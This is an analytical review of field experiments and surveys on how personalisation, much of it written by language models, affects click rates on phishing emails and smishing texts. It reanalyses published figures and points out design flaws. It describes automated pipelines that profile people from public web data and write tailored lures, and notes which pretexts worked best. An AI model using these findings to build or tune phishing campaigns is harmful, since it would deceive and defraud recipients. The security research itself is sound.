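Before chatbots, most experiments changed a few details in a fixed message. A language model can use public information about a person to write a whole message, including the pretext. The best evidence on whether such messages get more clicks is a field experiment by Czybik and colleagues on 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. They report that personalisation almost tripled the click rate. Among employees who could have received either kind of email, the increase was closer to 80%.

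### How the experiment worked

The web search found public information about 4,010 employees. The researchers divided the other 3,731 at random between the two generic emails, a password reset written by a person and a staff survey invitation written by a model.

A researcher personalised emails by hand for 100 people chosen at random from the 4,010 with public information. A model compiled profiles of the other 3,910, and the researchers sorted them into three groups of about equal size by profile length. They randomly chose 200 people from each group to receive a generic email, half of them the password reset and half the survey invitation. The remaining 3,310 people received an email personalised by a model.

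Language models did this personalisation automatically, summarising what the search had found, picking an invented sender to suit the person and writing the email. The researchers only read the emails before sending them and removed four with inappropriate content. They used small open models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Phi families, the largest with 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o, a larger commercial model from OpenAI, wrote the survey invitation.

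### Click rates on the same base

| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Per email sent | Per email delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a model | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Generic, by a model | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Generic, by a person | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 3.6% | 4.1% |

Per delivered email, the model's personalised emails got 2.8 times as many clicks as its generic email and 2.5 times as many as the password reset email.

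The paper's own figure for the effect of personalisation is 2.74, which matches the click rate for all personalised emails (354 of 3,276, or 10.8%) divided by the rate for all generic ones (144 of 3,653, or 3.9%). The 354 clicks include 24 on emails the researcher wrote, so the figure does not reflect language models alone. Without those emails, the ratio is 2.6.

*AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where two of the researchers work, gives a factor of 2.4 without explaining the calculation. Dividing 10.0% by 4.1% gives 2.4, but this mixes a rate per email sent with a rate per email delivered. In the paper, 2.4 is the ratio between the researcher's personalised emails and the models' (24.2% / 10.0%), so the announcement's figure may be that ratio, copied by mistake. The final paper keeps 2.74, and the conference abstract by Czybik and colleagues also has "almost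 triples".

### Comparing only people with public profiles

More seriously, all of these ratios mix the effect of personalisation with any difference between employees who have a public profile and those who do not. Everyone who received a personalised email had a public profile, but 86% of the people assigned a generic email did not.

Employees with a profile clicked on 5.9% of the generic emails they received (32 of 547), compared with 3.6% for employees without one (112 of 3,106), a relative risk of 1.6 (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4). One possible reason is that more of the addresses without a profile were out of use. About 17% of the generic emails to those addresses failed to arrive, compared with 9% for employees with a profile, and some that did arrive may have gone to mailboxes that nobody read.

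The paper's appendix contains the counts for a fairer comparison. Within each of the three profile groups, people were randomly assigned to receive either a generic or a personalised email.

| Length of profile | Personalised by a model | Generic, either writer | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 2.3 (1.2–4.3) |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 1.8 (1.0–3.2) |
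| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 1.2 (0.6–2.2) |
| All | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 32 of 547 (5.9%) | 1.8 (1.2–2.5) |

The relative risk falls from 2.6 to 1.8, so about half of the apparent gain disappears. With emails sent as the base, it would be 1.9. The interval is wide because so few people with profiles received a generic email. Splitting the generic emails further by writer gives six groups with rates from 3.3% to 7.6%, but each rate is based on three to seven clicks.

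A relative risk of 1.8 is close to the 1.5 that Sommestad and Karlzén found in experiments from before chatbots, and the two intervals overlap. Personalisation increased clicks on the models' messages in this experiment, but there is no good evidence that it increased them more than it had for messages written by people in earlier experiments.

### The emails also told different stories

The 1.8 still doesn't isolate the effect of personal details, because the personalised emails, mostly about conferences and collaborations, had different pretexts from the generic ones. Among people with profiles, the relative risk is 1.5 (0.96 to 2.4) compared with the survey invitation alone and 2.1 (1.2 to 3.5) compared with the password reset alone.

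The password-reset email was probably a weak baseline. The researchers had modelled it on messages from the university's earlier phishing training, so some employees may have recognised it. Its click rate was 4.1%, compared with 5.3% for a similar email sent to academic staff in 2024 and 7.0% for another generic email sent to the rest of the staff that year. The researchers suggest that employees had become better at spotting such emails, but say that holidays and inactive accounts may also explain the lower rate.

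A generic invitation to a conference would have been a better comparison. If 8% of the employees with profiles had clicked on that invitation, the relative risk of the personalised emails would have been 1.3 instead of 1.8. The 1.8 is still a fair estimate of this sender's gain over these two generic emails, since choosing a suitable story is part of tailoring.

### Fluent writing is not enough

The two generic emails at Braunschweig don't support the idea that language models might also raise click rates by writing well, without using any personal information. The email written by the model got slightly fewer clicks than the one written by a person, with a relative risk of 0.9 (0.7 to 1.3), although the two emails also used different stories.

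Larger studies of generic emails have mixed results. Czybik and colleagues summarise two of them. In *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats* (2025), Weinz, Zannone and colleagues tested 36,699 people in organisations of different sizes. Emails written by models sometimes did better than traditional phishing, and their click rates exceeded 30% in some cases, particularly in smaller companies. In *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues found that a model's emails did about as well as those written by people.

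Both studies used fixed templates, so their results are about the quality of the writing and the choice of story, not personalisation. The 30% click rate for a generic email is three times the rate for the personalised emails at Braunschweig, but the organisations and pretexts differed.

### Why longer profiles brought fewer clicks

In Czybik and colleagues' study, people with the longest profiles clicked on only 6.3% of the personalised emails, about half the rate of the other two groups. The researchers had expected more information about a person to make an email more convincing.

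The researchers attribute this to the models making poorer use of longer profiles. The models tended to repeat the few known facts when they had little to work with, but paraphrased and drifted to other topics when they had more. To measure this, the researchers compared the 15 most frequent words in each profile with those in the email. The overlap was in the lowest bracket for 70% of emails based on long profiles, compared with 62% for medium profiles and 65% for short ones. The emails reused a median of 17% of the words in long profiles and 18% of those in medium and short ones.

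These differences seem too small to halve the click rate. Word overlap is also a crude measure, since a good paraphrase can suit a person just as well as a copied phrase. A larger difference appeared one step earlier, when the model turned search results into profiles. Long profiles shared much less vocabulary with their source web pages than short ones did, and the researchers suspect that the model left out important details or added speculation. Long profiles may therefore contain more mistakes. Profile length also does not directly measure how much is known about someone, because a model can write a long profile from very little information.

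Alternatively, the employees with long profiles may themselves have been different. Many are probably established academics, who receive so many unsolicited conference invitations that another one is easy to ignore. They do not seem to have been more careful in general, because they clicked on generic emails exactly as often as people with short profiles, but this comparison is based on only ten clicks in each group. An experiment could test the two explanations by giving the model only a short extract of the profile for half of the people with long ones.

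It is also possible that the effect of personalisation did not fall. The drop from 12.7% to 6.3% is too large to be chance, but the relative risks of 2.3 and 1.2 have wide, overlapping intervals. There were too few generic emails to tell whether personalisation had less effect on people with long profiles or whether they would have clicked less on any email about conferences.

### A person did better, but at a much higher cost

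The researcher who personalised emails by hand used the same information and invented senders as the models. Each person took seven minutes, five of them spent on research. People clicked on 24.2% of these emails, 2.3 times the rate for the models' emails (1.6 to 3.4) and 4.1 times the rate for the generic emails sent to people with profiles (2.6 to 6.7).

This is the clearest evidence that personalisation could achieve more than the models did. The information and senders were the same, so the expert most likely did better by choosing facts more judiciously and writing better. But one person wrote all 100 of the expert emails, and another expert might have done better or worse.

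The advantage of the models is their low cost. Producing 4,010 emails took about 50 hours on one graphics processor and cost about $120, including $20 for web searches, which is where the figure of $0.03 per email comes from. Elsewhere, the paper mentions a budget of $150 for 3,310 emails, which would be closer to $0.05 each.

The low cost was already known. Czybik and colleagues note that in 2023 Julian Hazell had a model write emails to more than 600 members of the UK Parliament for a few cents each. Hazell never sent them, so his work did not measure clicks. A lower cost lets a sender personalise messages for more people, but it does not change how much personalisation raises the click rate.

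### A much larger effect among volunteers

*Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reported much higher click rates from an experiment with 101 volunteers. A 2024 preprint reported the same experiment. The volunteers came from universities, and each received a $5 gift card or had a donation made to charity. They gave their affiliation and field when they signed up, and expected targeted marketing emails.

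The researchers randomly assigned each volunteer to one of four groups:

| Email | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Control, adapted from spam | 3 of 26 | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| Automated | 14 of 26 | 54% |
| Automated, with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% |

The paper states the count for the expert group, and the other counts can be calculated from its percentages. For the automated emails, GPT-4o looked up each volunteer and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the text. Each email cost about four cents, not including the estimated 260 hours it took to build the system.

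Recipients were 4.7 times as likely to click on a link in the automated emails as in the control email, with an interval from 1.5 to 14. But the control email advertised a research workshop that required payment, so personalisation is only one possible reason for the difference.

The experts' email is a more useful comparison. Heiding and colleagues call it semi-personalised, but the whole group received the same email, addressed to each recipient by name, about a research project that suited students and researchers in many fields. It did as well as the automated emails, which were based on individual research, with a relative risk of 1.0 for the automated emails compared with the experts' (0.6 to 1.7). One would expect this if a single story already suited most of the group. The researchers expect the same email to do worse in a larger, more varied group, which is plausible but untested.

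Among the volunteers who answered the follow-up questions, about 40% of those who received an automated email said the personalisation had made them trust it, compared with about 20% in the expert group. Yet the two groups clicked at the same rate. People may notice personal details and mention them afterwards even if those details didn't affect whether they clicked.

A formatting error makes the expert group harder to interpret. In 11 of its 24 emails, the link covered a long block of text instead of a few words. Eight of the 11 people who received those emails clicked, compared with five of the other 13. The difference could easily be chance, but if the larger link led more people to click, correctly formatted expert emails would have done worse than the automated ones.

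Human help made no measurable difference to the click rate, which was 56% with help and 54% without. The researchers edited the text of 48% of the emails in the human-assisted group, usually by changing a word or two.

### Why the click rates differ fivefold

The volunteers clicked on 54% of the automated emails, about five times the 10.4% at Braunschweig. Part of this gap is unrelated to personalisation, because the volunteers also clicked on generic emails twice as often as Braunschweig employees with profiles did (12% compared with 5.9%). The remaining factor of about 2.6 is the ratio of the two relative risks, 4.7 for the volunteers and 1.8 at Braunschweig. This division is rough because the volunteers' generic rate is based on only three clicks.

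The volunteers had good reasons to click. They had agreed to receive emails based on information they provided, so a message from a stranger about their field would not have surprised them. Some were looking for jobs or research programmes. The Braunschweig employees included administrative and technical staff, had not volunteered, and had received a phishing warning a week earlier.

The automated emails may also have been better. Heiding and colleagues used larger models and worked hard on the instructions, while Czybik and colleagues deliberately avoided extensive tuning. Heiding's team also knew the volunteers' affiliation and field, which made it easier to find the right person than at Braunschweig, where the search began with only an email address. Heiding's software collected information that the researchers judged accurate and sufficient in 88% of cases.

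Neither experiment varied these conditions separately, so the results can't show how much each contributed. But the 54% is a poor forecast for people who have not signed up to receive emails.

### Do models match human experts?

The models got less than half as many clicks per email as the human expert at Braunschweig, but just as many as the experts in the volunteer experiment. Chance is unlikely to explain all of the difference between these two results. However, the volunteer experiment was too small to show that models and experts were equally good. Its results are compatible with the models being anywhere from 40% less effective than the experts to 70% more effective.

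The human benchmarks also differed. At Braunschweig, an expert researched each person and wrote a separate email, while in the volunteer experiment the experts wrote one email for everybody. The volunteer experiment therefore does not test whether a model is as good as a person at tailoring a message to an individual.

*Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which emails written by people also drew more clicks than those written by GPT-4 alone. The 112 participants listed their activities, recent purchases and newsletters in a survey when they signed up. The researchers used the answers to personalise the emails, though Czybik and colleagues classify the study as generic phishing. The click rate was 19% to 28% for the control emails, 30% to 44% for those written by GPT-4, and 69% to 79%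 for those written by people. The human writers followed the V-Triad, a set of rules for making phishing emails credible and relevant. Emails that combined GPT-4 with these rules had a click rate of 43% to 81%.

Across these ranges, GPT-4's emails did 1.1 to 2.3 times as well as the control emails, and the people's emails did 1.6 to 2.6 times as well as GPT-4's. Both results fit those from Braunschweig, even though the participants were again volunteers and clicked much more often. The evidence that models had caught up with experts by 2024 therefore depends mainly on one email sent to 24 people.

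### Smaller tests of personalised emails

*Artificial Scams* (Maroni, 2026), a master's thesis at Politecnico di Milano, compared automated personalised emails with a generic email among students. Eight of the 28 students who received a personalised email clicked, compared with one of the 27 who received the generic one.

| Participants | Personalised by a model | Generic | Relative risk (95% interval) |
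|---|---|---|---|
| Braunschweig employees with profiles | 10.4% | 5.9% | 1.8 (1.2–2.5) |
| University volunteers | 54% | 12% | 4.7 (1.5–14) |
| Milan students | 29% | 4% | 7.7 (1.0–58) |

The Milan result is weak evidence for the size of the effect because the generic group had only one click and the two groups were selected differently. The students who received personalised emails had volunteered through a form sent to courses related to cybersecurity and machine learning. The generic group came from a list supplied by the university's IT department and received their email about three weeks later. The two groups could have had different click rates even if everyone had received the same message.

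The three intervals overlap, so the experiments do not clearly contradict each other. If they were weighted by precision, the Braunschweig experiment would receive almost nine-tenths of the weight. The smaller experiments have the larger ratios, which may be because small studies without a striking result are less likely to be published.

Maroni checked afterwards whether the topic of each email sent to the personalised group in Milan matched something on the student's social media profiles. Seven of the 14 students whose topic matched clicked, but only one of the 14 whose topic was generic or irrelevant did, which is close to the rate for the generic email. This supports the idea that personalisation works by finding a story that suits the person, although students whose interests are easy to find online may also be more likely to click.

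None of the five emails with a wrong name got a click, while eight of the 23 with the right name did. Maroni concludes that the correct name is necessary, but the sample is too small to show this. If the name made no difference, there would still be a 16% chance that all eight clicks came from emails with the right name. Two students replied to point out a wrong name or interest, and a third replied that the email was phishing.

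*Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a thesis at Utrecht University, also found that more personal detail does not always make an email more effective. Employees of a professional services organisation clicked more on personalised emails than employees had on generic ones in the past. However, emails adapted to the organisation led more people to complete the requested action than emails adapted to the individual. The thesis suggests that too much personal detail can arouse suspicion, which would also fit the result for long profiles at Braunschweig.

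The comparison with past emails is less reliable than the one between levels of personalisation, because the staff, the season or the pretext may have changed. Utrecht University's *Welcome to our study on Generative AI effectiveness in email* describes a better original plan, in which some employees would be randomly assigned a generic email. The plan limited personal information to facts such as job title, department and office, so the individual emails may not have been very personal.

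### Would newer models get more clicks?

The Braunschweig experiment and the two by Heiding's team all used models from early 2025 or before, and much more capable ones are now available. Czybik and colleagues expect newer models to do better. In a small trial with consenting participants, ChatGPT compiled better profiles than the team's local models. But the trial did not measure clicks, and in the Braunschweig experiment longer profiles did not lead to more clicks.

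In the two experiments by Heiding's team, click rates rose from between 30% and 44% for GPT-4 to 54% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the model was not the only thing that changed. The earlier emails used answers from a survey, while the later ones used information from the web. The later participants were also different people, and they clicked less on the control email. The team judged that 71% of the later emails needed no changes, compared with 25% of the earlier ones, but it was rating its own emails.

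The Utrecht thesis directly compared GPT-4o with its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, and found no significant difference. This suggests that a stronger model does not automatically get more clicks, at least when it has little personal information to work with. The result is weak evidence about current models, which differ from GPT-4o far more than GPT-4o-mini does.

Other studies from 2026 do not measure clicks. Francia and colleagues asked people what they would do, and *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had participants rate model-written emails alongside real phishing emails. For ethical reasons, the second study did not send the model-written emails to the people described in them.

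The human expert's result is the best available indication of how much models could improve. If a newer model wrote as well as the researcher at Braunschweig, the relative risk among people with profiles would rise from 1.8 to about 4.1. Although Czybik and colleagues treat the human result as an upper bound for better models, it came from one person who spent seven minutes on each email, and a model could do better, especially if it spent longer on research. None of these experiments measured clicks on emails written by current models, so any figure above 1.8 for them is an inference from their improvement at other tasks.

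## What experiments with text messages have measured

In the main experiments with text messages, researchers have either sent generic texts to people's phones and counted the clicks, or shown people personalised texts written by a model, but only on paper. Surveys and interviews add some evidence on how people decide whether a text is genuine.

### A live experiment with generic texts

Most of the evidence on observed clicks comes from *Users Really Do Respond To Smishing* (Rahman, Timko and colleagues, 2022), which appeared at a conference in 2023. The researchers sent simulated phishing texts to volunteers' own phones between 25 November and 23 December 2021. They recruited people through social media and university departments for what they called a behavioural study of how well texts convey information, and the advertisements didn't mention phishing. Participants consented, provided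 a phone number and an email address, and could win a $50 gift card. After deleting duplicate and invalid entries, the researchers had 622 phone numbers.

All eight messages were generic. The pretexts were a gift card, a prize awaiting delivery, a job offer, a bank alert, a warning about an account login, a private video, and threats of legal action by the police or the tax authority. Some messages contained a link, while others invited a reply or a call.

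In the first round, the researchers randomly chose which numbers would receive each of seven messages. In the second, they sent a different message to people they had already reached and to a random sample of the others. They used some messages in both rounds, usually sending them from a different phone number the second time, for a total of twelve experiments. They explained the study to anyone who responded and asked what had convinced them.

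The texts reached 265 people, most of whom received two. The 454 delivered messages drew 69 responses, a rate of 15.2%. The rate ranged from 0% for one version of the police threat to 34.6% for the login warning. But only nine people received that version of the threat and 26 received the login warning, so the 95% intervals are wide, at 0% to 30% and 19% to 54%. If all the messages had been equally effective, differences as large as those between the twelve groups would have occurred by chance about one time in 20. The experiment therefore estimates the average response rate for generic texts more reliably than the rate for any single pretext.

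### Clicks, replies and calls

Five of the experiments used texts with a link. They produced 34 clicks on 187 delivered texts, a click-through rate of 18.2%. This is the figure to use in a forecast about clicks, since the 15.2% also includes replies and calls.

| Text with a link | Clicks | Rate per delivered text (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Login warning | 8 of 26 | 31% (17–50%) |
| Gift card, first round | 8 of 30 | 27% (14–44%) |
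| Prize awaiting delivery | 10 of 60 | 17% (9–28%) |
| Private video | 4 of 30 | 13% (5–30%) |
| Gift card, second round | 4 of 41 | 10% (4–23%) |
| All | 34 of 187 | 18% (13–24%) |

In one place the paper mentions 44 clicks, but its results for the individual experiments add up to 34.

The gift-card text drew a higher rate of total responses in the first round (9 of 30) than in the second (5 of 41). Rahman and colleagues compared the rounds to test whether people become more careful after an earlier smishing text, and found no significant difference. Timing may also explain the gap. The text referred to Thanksgiving shopping, and the first round began on Thanksgiving Day. By the second round the holiday was over, so the text may have matched fewer people's recent activity.

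Replies and calls were less common than clicks. The paper reports rates of 14.5% for replies and 9.2% for calls, but these include people who replied or called when the text had invited something else. Of the 152 texts that invited a reply, 17 got one (11.2%), and of the 141 that invited a call, 8 led to one (5.7%). The call rate may be low because calling takes more effort than tapping a link, or because every text that invited a call was a threat supposedly from the police or the tax authority.

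Half of the 22 replies said only "STOP". The researchers counted these people as potential victims because any reply helps the sender by confirming that the number is active. But someone who asks for the messages to stop probably did not believe the story. Without these replies, the overall response rate falls from 15.2% to 12.8% (58 of 454).

The change is larger for individual messages. In the first round, the job offer got five responses from 29 delivered texts (17.2%), but four of those responses were "STOP". Without them, the rate is 3.4%. The records are not fully consistent, because the paper also attributes four "STOP" replies to the private-video text, while its main results show no replies to that text. None of this affects the click rates.

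### Why people clicked

Some people click on a text they know is fake, so a click does not prove that the text deceived them. When the researchers asked people why they had responded, only eight gave a usable answer, and five of those said they had known the message was fake. The five included both people who explained a click. One was curious, and the other finds such messages funny and opens them to learn how the scams work. The three who had believed the message had all called about the tax threat. One of them found it realistic because the number had the area code of their school's city.

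Eight answers are too few to estimate how many clicks came from curiosity, but such clicks could weaken the measured effect of personalisation. Suppose 18% of people click on a generic text, including 6% who know it is fake and are just curious. If personalisation doubled the other clicks from 12% to 24% but didn't affect the curious ones, the total would rise to 30%, giving a relative risk of 1.7 instead of 2.

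Because the researchers could not link clicks to individuals, it is unclear how many different people clicked, and the differences the paper reports by age and ethnicity are based only on replies and calls.

The experiment also can't show which features of a text increase clicks. Rahman and colleagues found significantly higher odds of a response to texts that impersonated Facebook or Walmart than to the tax threat. They also found significantly higher odds for a text that invited both a click and a reply than for texts that invited only a click. But only the Facebook text invited both, so these two findings are not independent. The Facebook and Walmart texts also contained links, while the tax threat invited a call.

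The sender's area code is the closest the experiment came to adapting a text to its recipients. The paper compares local with toll-free numbers, but the texts in that comparison also told different stories. Comparing only the threats is fairer, because both were sent from both kinds of number, although in different rounds. Six of the 95 people who received a threat from a local number called, as did two of the 46 who received one from a toll-free number. These are too few calls to show whether a local number makes people more likely to call.

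### Nearly half of the texts did not arrive

Of 920 attempts to send a text, 436 failed. Another 30 texts left the bulk-messaging service, Twilio, without any confirmation that they had arrived.

| Round | Attempts | Delivered | Number unknown or unreachable | Filtered | Unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 622 | 260 | 350 | 0 | 12 |
| Second | 298 | 194 | 12 | 74 | 18 |
| Both | 920 | 454 | 362 | 74 | 30 |

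Problems with the phone numbers, not filters, caused most of the delivery failures. Some people may have entered the prize draw with a wrong number or a landline, though the researchers did not investigate this. The second round had few such failures because it mostly used numbers that had already worked.

Twilio or the phone carriers filtered 74 texts, all in the second round. They stopped 40 of the 50 police threats sent from a toll-free number and 34 of the 99 texts about the prize. In the first round, they filtered none of the 75 copies of the same police threat sent from a local number. Filters can therefore stop most copies of a text in one round and none in another, which matters for forecasts about real campaigns.

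Counting failed deliveries cuts the click rate by more than half. The researchers tried to send 425 texts with links, and the 34 clicks amount to 8.0% of attempts, compared with 18.2% of delivered texts. The 8.0% mostly reflects the quality of this particular list of numbers. Recipients may not have seen even the "delivered" texts, because that status only means the carrier confirmed delivery, and an app on the phone could still have hidden the message.

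Another reason for caution about the 18.2% is that participants had given their numbers to a study about text messages roughly a week before the experiment. Some may have clicked because they were expecting a text from the researchers, while others may have been more suspicious than usual. Rahman and colleagues believe that obtaining consent may have biased the results, but the direction of any bias is unclear.

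There is little other live evidence to check the rate against. Rahman and colleagues describe an earlier test by Blancaflor and colleagues, in which one of 24 people clicked on a link sent by text. The 95% interval for that result is roughly 1% to 20%, which is compatible with a true rate of 18% or much lower.

### Personalised texts by a model and by students

In *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), Francia, Hansen and colleagues make the most direct comparison of personalised texts written by a model and by people. They published a revised version with a fuller analysis in August 2026. Their email survey, *Engineered Persuasion*, is a separate study.

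The researchers asked volunteers about their job and workplace, their hobbies, and something they owned and had recently posted about on social media. GPT-4 and a group of cybersecurity students then received the same details and wrote texts about each topic. For each volunteer, the researchers randomly chose two texts per topic from GPT-4 and two from the students, 12 in total.

Of the 41 people who signed up, 25 came to an interview. They received the 12 texts on separate sheets of paper, sorted them from most to least convincing, and marked the point above which they would have clicked. They did not yet know that a model had written half of the texts.

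| Texts | Intended clicks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4 | 42 of 150 | 28.0% |
| Written by students | 32 of 150 | 21.3% |
| About the person's job | 38 of 100 | 38% |
| About a hobby | 19 of 100 | 19% |
| About a social media post | 17 of 100 | 17% |

The difference between the model and the students is 6.7 percentage points in the model's favour (a relative risk of 1.3), with a 95% interval from 2.9 points in the students' favour to 16.3 points in the model's. The study therefore shows neither that the model was better nor that the two were equally good.

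The first version of the paper made a stronger claim in its abstract, that the model's texts were "most often perceived as more convincing", even though its tests found no significant difference in either the rankings or the intended clicks. It also estimated an 80% probability that the model's texts had higher odds of an intended click, but only a 20% probability that the odds were more than 50% higher. The 2026 version concludes that the data establish neither superiority nor equivalence, which is a fairer summary of the same interviews.

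The links may have given the model an advantage. Most of the students (71%) had written a placeholder instead of a web address, and the researchers replaced these with a shortened link. Only one of the model's texts had a placeholder. Ten of the 25 participants said that shortened links made them wary, so some of the students' texts may have ranked lower because of a link the students had not chosen. Emojis may have put the model at a disadvantage, since they appeared in 66% of its texts and 2% of the students', and six participants said that emojis made a text less credible.

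The students also set a low standard, because they were novices working under time pressure. A model that matches them may still do worse than an expert. In the Braunschweig email experiment, the expert got more than twice as many clicks as the models.

After learning that a model had written some of the texts, participants identified the source correctly 52% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. Several thought that typos and slang pointed to a human writer.

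### Which personal details were convincing

The topic of a text made more difference than its writer. People said they would click on twice as many texts about their job as about their hobbies, and the difference remained statistically significant when Francia and colleagues accounted for each person judging several texts. This fits the evidence from email that the choice of story matters a great deal. All 12 texts were personalised, so the job-related ones did better because of which personal details they used.

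The interviews suggest some reasons. Seventeen participants said a text was more convincing when it matched their interests or responsibilities. A credit union employee said one text looked just like the fraud alerts they received at work. But some participants said their employer would never contact them by text, which made work-related texts less convincing. One participant had been told at work that all genuine messages would arrive by email.

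Personal details could also make a text less convincing. Seven participants noticed mistakes such as a colleague who didn't exist or a task that wasn't part of their job. Others rejected texts about hobbies they had given up or an author they didn't like. The texts contained these mistakes even though the participants had supplied the information themselves. A model that has to find the right person on the web would probably make more, so the intended-click rates may be higher than such a model would achieve.

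### The missing generic text

The study cannot answer the main question because it had no generic text for comparison. The relative risk for the model's personalised texts would be 1.4 if participants had said they would click on 20% of generic texts, and 2.8 if they had said 10%. The study provides no evidence favouring either figure.

The 18.2% from the live experiment can't serve as the missing base rate either. Dividing 28.0% by 18.2% would compare intended clicks on paper with observed clicks on phones, among different people and with different stories, even though the answer, 1.5, is close to some of the results from email. The participants with printed texts also saw no sender's number and took 10 to 15 minutes to sort 12 messages, far longer than most people spend on a text. The researchers haven't tested whether the point that participants marked predicts what they would do with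 a live message.

In their 2026 review of 119 papers, Pritom and colleagues list no live trial of personalised or model-written texts among the user studies. They may have missed some work because they screened only the first ten pages of results for each set of keywords and included papers only up to 2025. But in August 2026, Francia and colleagues still described direct evidence on personalised texts as limited.

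The closest substitute for a direct test is a WhatsApp role-play by Gupta and colleagues. Participants were about 1.5 times as likely to say they would click or reply when a message used their own name. But the study measured only stated intentions, and the name was the only form of personalisation it tested.

### Mistrust of genuine texts

In other studies, people try to tell real texts from fake ones. These studies do not measure clicks, but they help to explain why people may distrust even a personalised text. Many people now doubt genuine texts almost as much as fake ones.

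*Understanding Influences on SMS Phishing Detection* (Timko, Hernandez Castillo and Rahman, presented in February 2025) showed 187 smartphone users in the United States 16 screenshots of texts, nine real and seven fake. Participants first rated how likely they were to click, reply or call, without knowing that the study was about security. Later they judged whether each text was real.

| Answer | Fake texts | Real texts |
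|---|---|---|
| "Fake" | 51.6% | 41.5% |
| "Real" | 25.3% | 32.0% |
| "I don't know" | 23.1% | 26.5% |

The paper reports that, leaving out "I don't know" answers, people correctly identified 67.1% of the fake texts and 43.6% of the real ones. The first figure overstates how well they could spot fakes, because someone who called every text fake would get 100% of the fake texts right. The participants also called 56% of the real texts fake.

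Participants distinguished even less between fake and real texts when asked what they would do, saying they would at least "probably" interact with 31% of the fake ones and 32% of the real ones. The 31% is well above the 18.2% click rate in the live experiment, but it also includes replies and calls, and the messages were different.

Faklaris describes similar mistrust in a survey she ran with two colleagues in 2023. About 18% of participants fell for simulated smishing, but 76.5% wrongly judged simulated genuine texts to be fake. She suggests that most phone users may now assume any text is a scam, but says more research is needed to confirm this.

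A 2021 survey by Clasen and colleagues found less mistrust. According to Pritom and colleagues, its 576 participants correctly classified between 72% and 75% of real and fake texts. People may have become more suspicious since then, but the surveys also used different texts, and clumsy but genuine messages would make any group look mistrustful.

Interviews give some idea of what makes people trust a text. In *What Drives SMiShing Susceptibility?*, Tabassum, Faklaris and Lipford (2024) interviewed 29 phone users in a city in the southeastern United States. Each person saw three pairs of texts, with one genuine and one fraudulent text in each pair, and explained their thinking aloud. Seven of 14 people thought a real payment message was fraudulent, partly because its format looked unofficial, and six of 13 misjudged another genuine text, which contained several links.

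Personal information was the most common reason for trusting a text, mentioned by 14 of the 29 participants. In the two pairs where the genuine text contained such details, 10 of 14 and 14 of 17 people identified it correctly. Eleven participants trusted texts they were expecting. This could help scammers. One participant had clicked on a fake delivery notice while waiting for a parcel, and another had believed a gift-card scam while expecting a real gift card.

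General mistrust of texts could make personalisation either more or less effective. If people ignore most texts but accept a personal detail as proof that one is genuine, the relative risk could be higher than in email. But 17 of the participants Tabassum and colleagues interviewed treated any text with a link as suspicious. If they behave that way in practice, no personal detail will persuade them to click.

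The survey by Timko and colleagues gives another reason to expect a limited effect. Participants marked the parts of each screenshot that affected how comfortable they felt about responding. Those who marked the sender or the link were more likely to recognise a fake text, while marking the story made no significant difference. Personalising the story does not change the sender or the link, so it may do little to fool people who check them. However, participants chose where to look, and those who checked the sender may have known more about scams.

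The kind of personal detail also matters. One participant in the interviews trusted a bank's text because it included the last four digits of her card, which she thought would be hard for scammers to get. A model that searches the web can find someone's job or hobby, but it would normally need stolen data to include those digits. The interviews therefore support the claim that private details make a text credible, but they are much weaker evidence that the public details used in the email experiments would do the same.

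## What changes when the message is a text

The email results carry over to texts only if the relative risk stays about the same, though the base rate can change. If people click on 18% of generic texts, as in the live experiment, the Braunschweig relative risk of 1.8 would mean they click on about 32% of personalised texts.

Some features of text messages should mainly change the base rate of clicking, while others could make personal details more or less persuasive. Most of the measurements concern the base rate.

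### The same message by email and on Facebook

In *Unpacking Spear Phishing Susceptibility*, Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth sent the party-pictures message to 1,255 people, nearly all of them students in Germany, in January 2014. Of the 975 who received it by email, 194 clicked (20%), compared with 119 of the 280 who received it on Facebook (42.5%). Facebook recipients were 2.1 times as likely to click as email recipients (95% interval 1.8 to 2.6).

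Neither version used the recipient's name or any other personal detail, so the experiment compares only the base rates for email and Facebook. It can't show whether personalisation would have worked better in one channel. If personal details had added 10 percentage points to both rates, the relative risk of personalisation would have been 1.5 by email and 1.2 on Facebook. If they had doubled both rates, it would have been 2 in each.

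The evidence for a channel effect is also confounded, because Benenson and colleagues did not assign people to channels at random. They recruited the email group through one university's mailing list and the Facebook group through student groups at several universities. The invented Facebook senders also belonged to the same Facebook group as the recipients, so they may have looked less like strangers.

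An earlier experiment by Benenson's team had the opposite result:

| Experiment | Greeting | Email | Facebook | Facebook compared with email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2013 | First name | 56% of 158 | 38% of 240 | 0.7 |
| January 2014 | No name | 20% of 975 | 42.5% of 280 | 2.1 |

The Facebook click rates are similar in the two experiments, but the email click rate is 2.8 times as high with a first name as without one. Benenson and colleagues suggest that a name is persuasive in an email but not on Facebook, where every sender can see it. If they are right, how much personalisation helps depends on the channel, and the third assumption is false.

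However, the researchers say they have no evidence for this explanation yet. The two experiments also differed in season, pretext and share of men (61% and 28%). A factor of 2.8 would be a surprisingly large effect for a first name, because it is above the 95% intervals from both randomised email experiments with a name or a personalised opening. Those intervals end at 1.65 and 2.1.

An email address often contains its owner's name, and a Facebook profile displays it, but a phone number doesn't reveal it. By the same reasoning, a name should be at least as persuasive in a text from a stranger as in an email.

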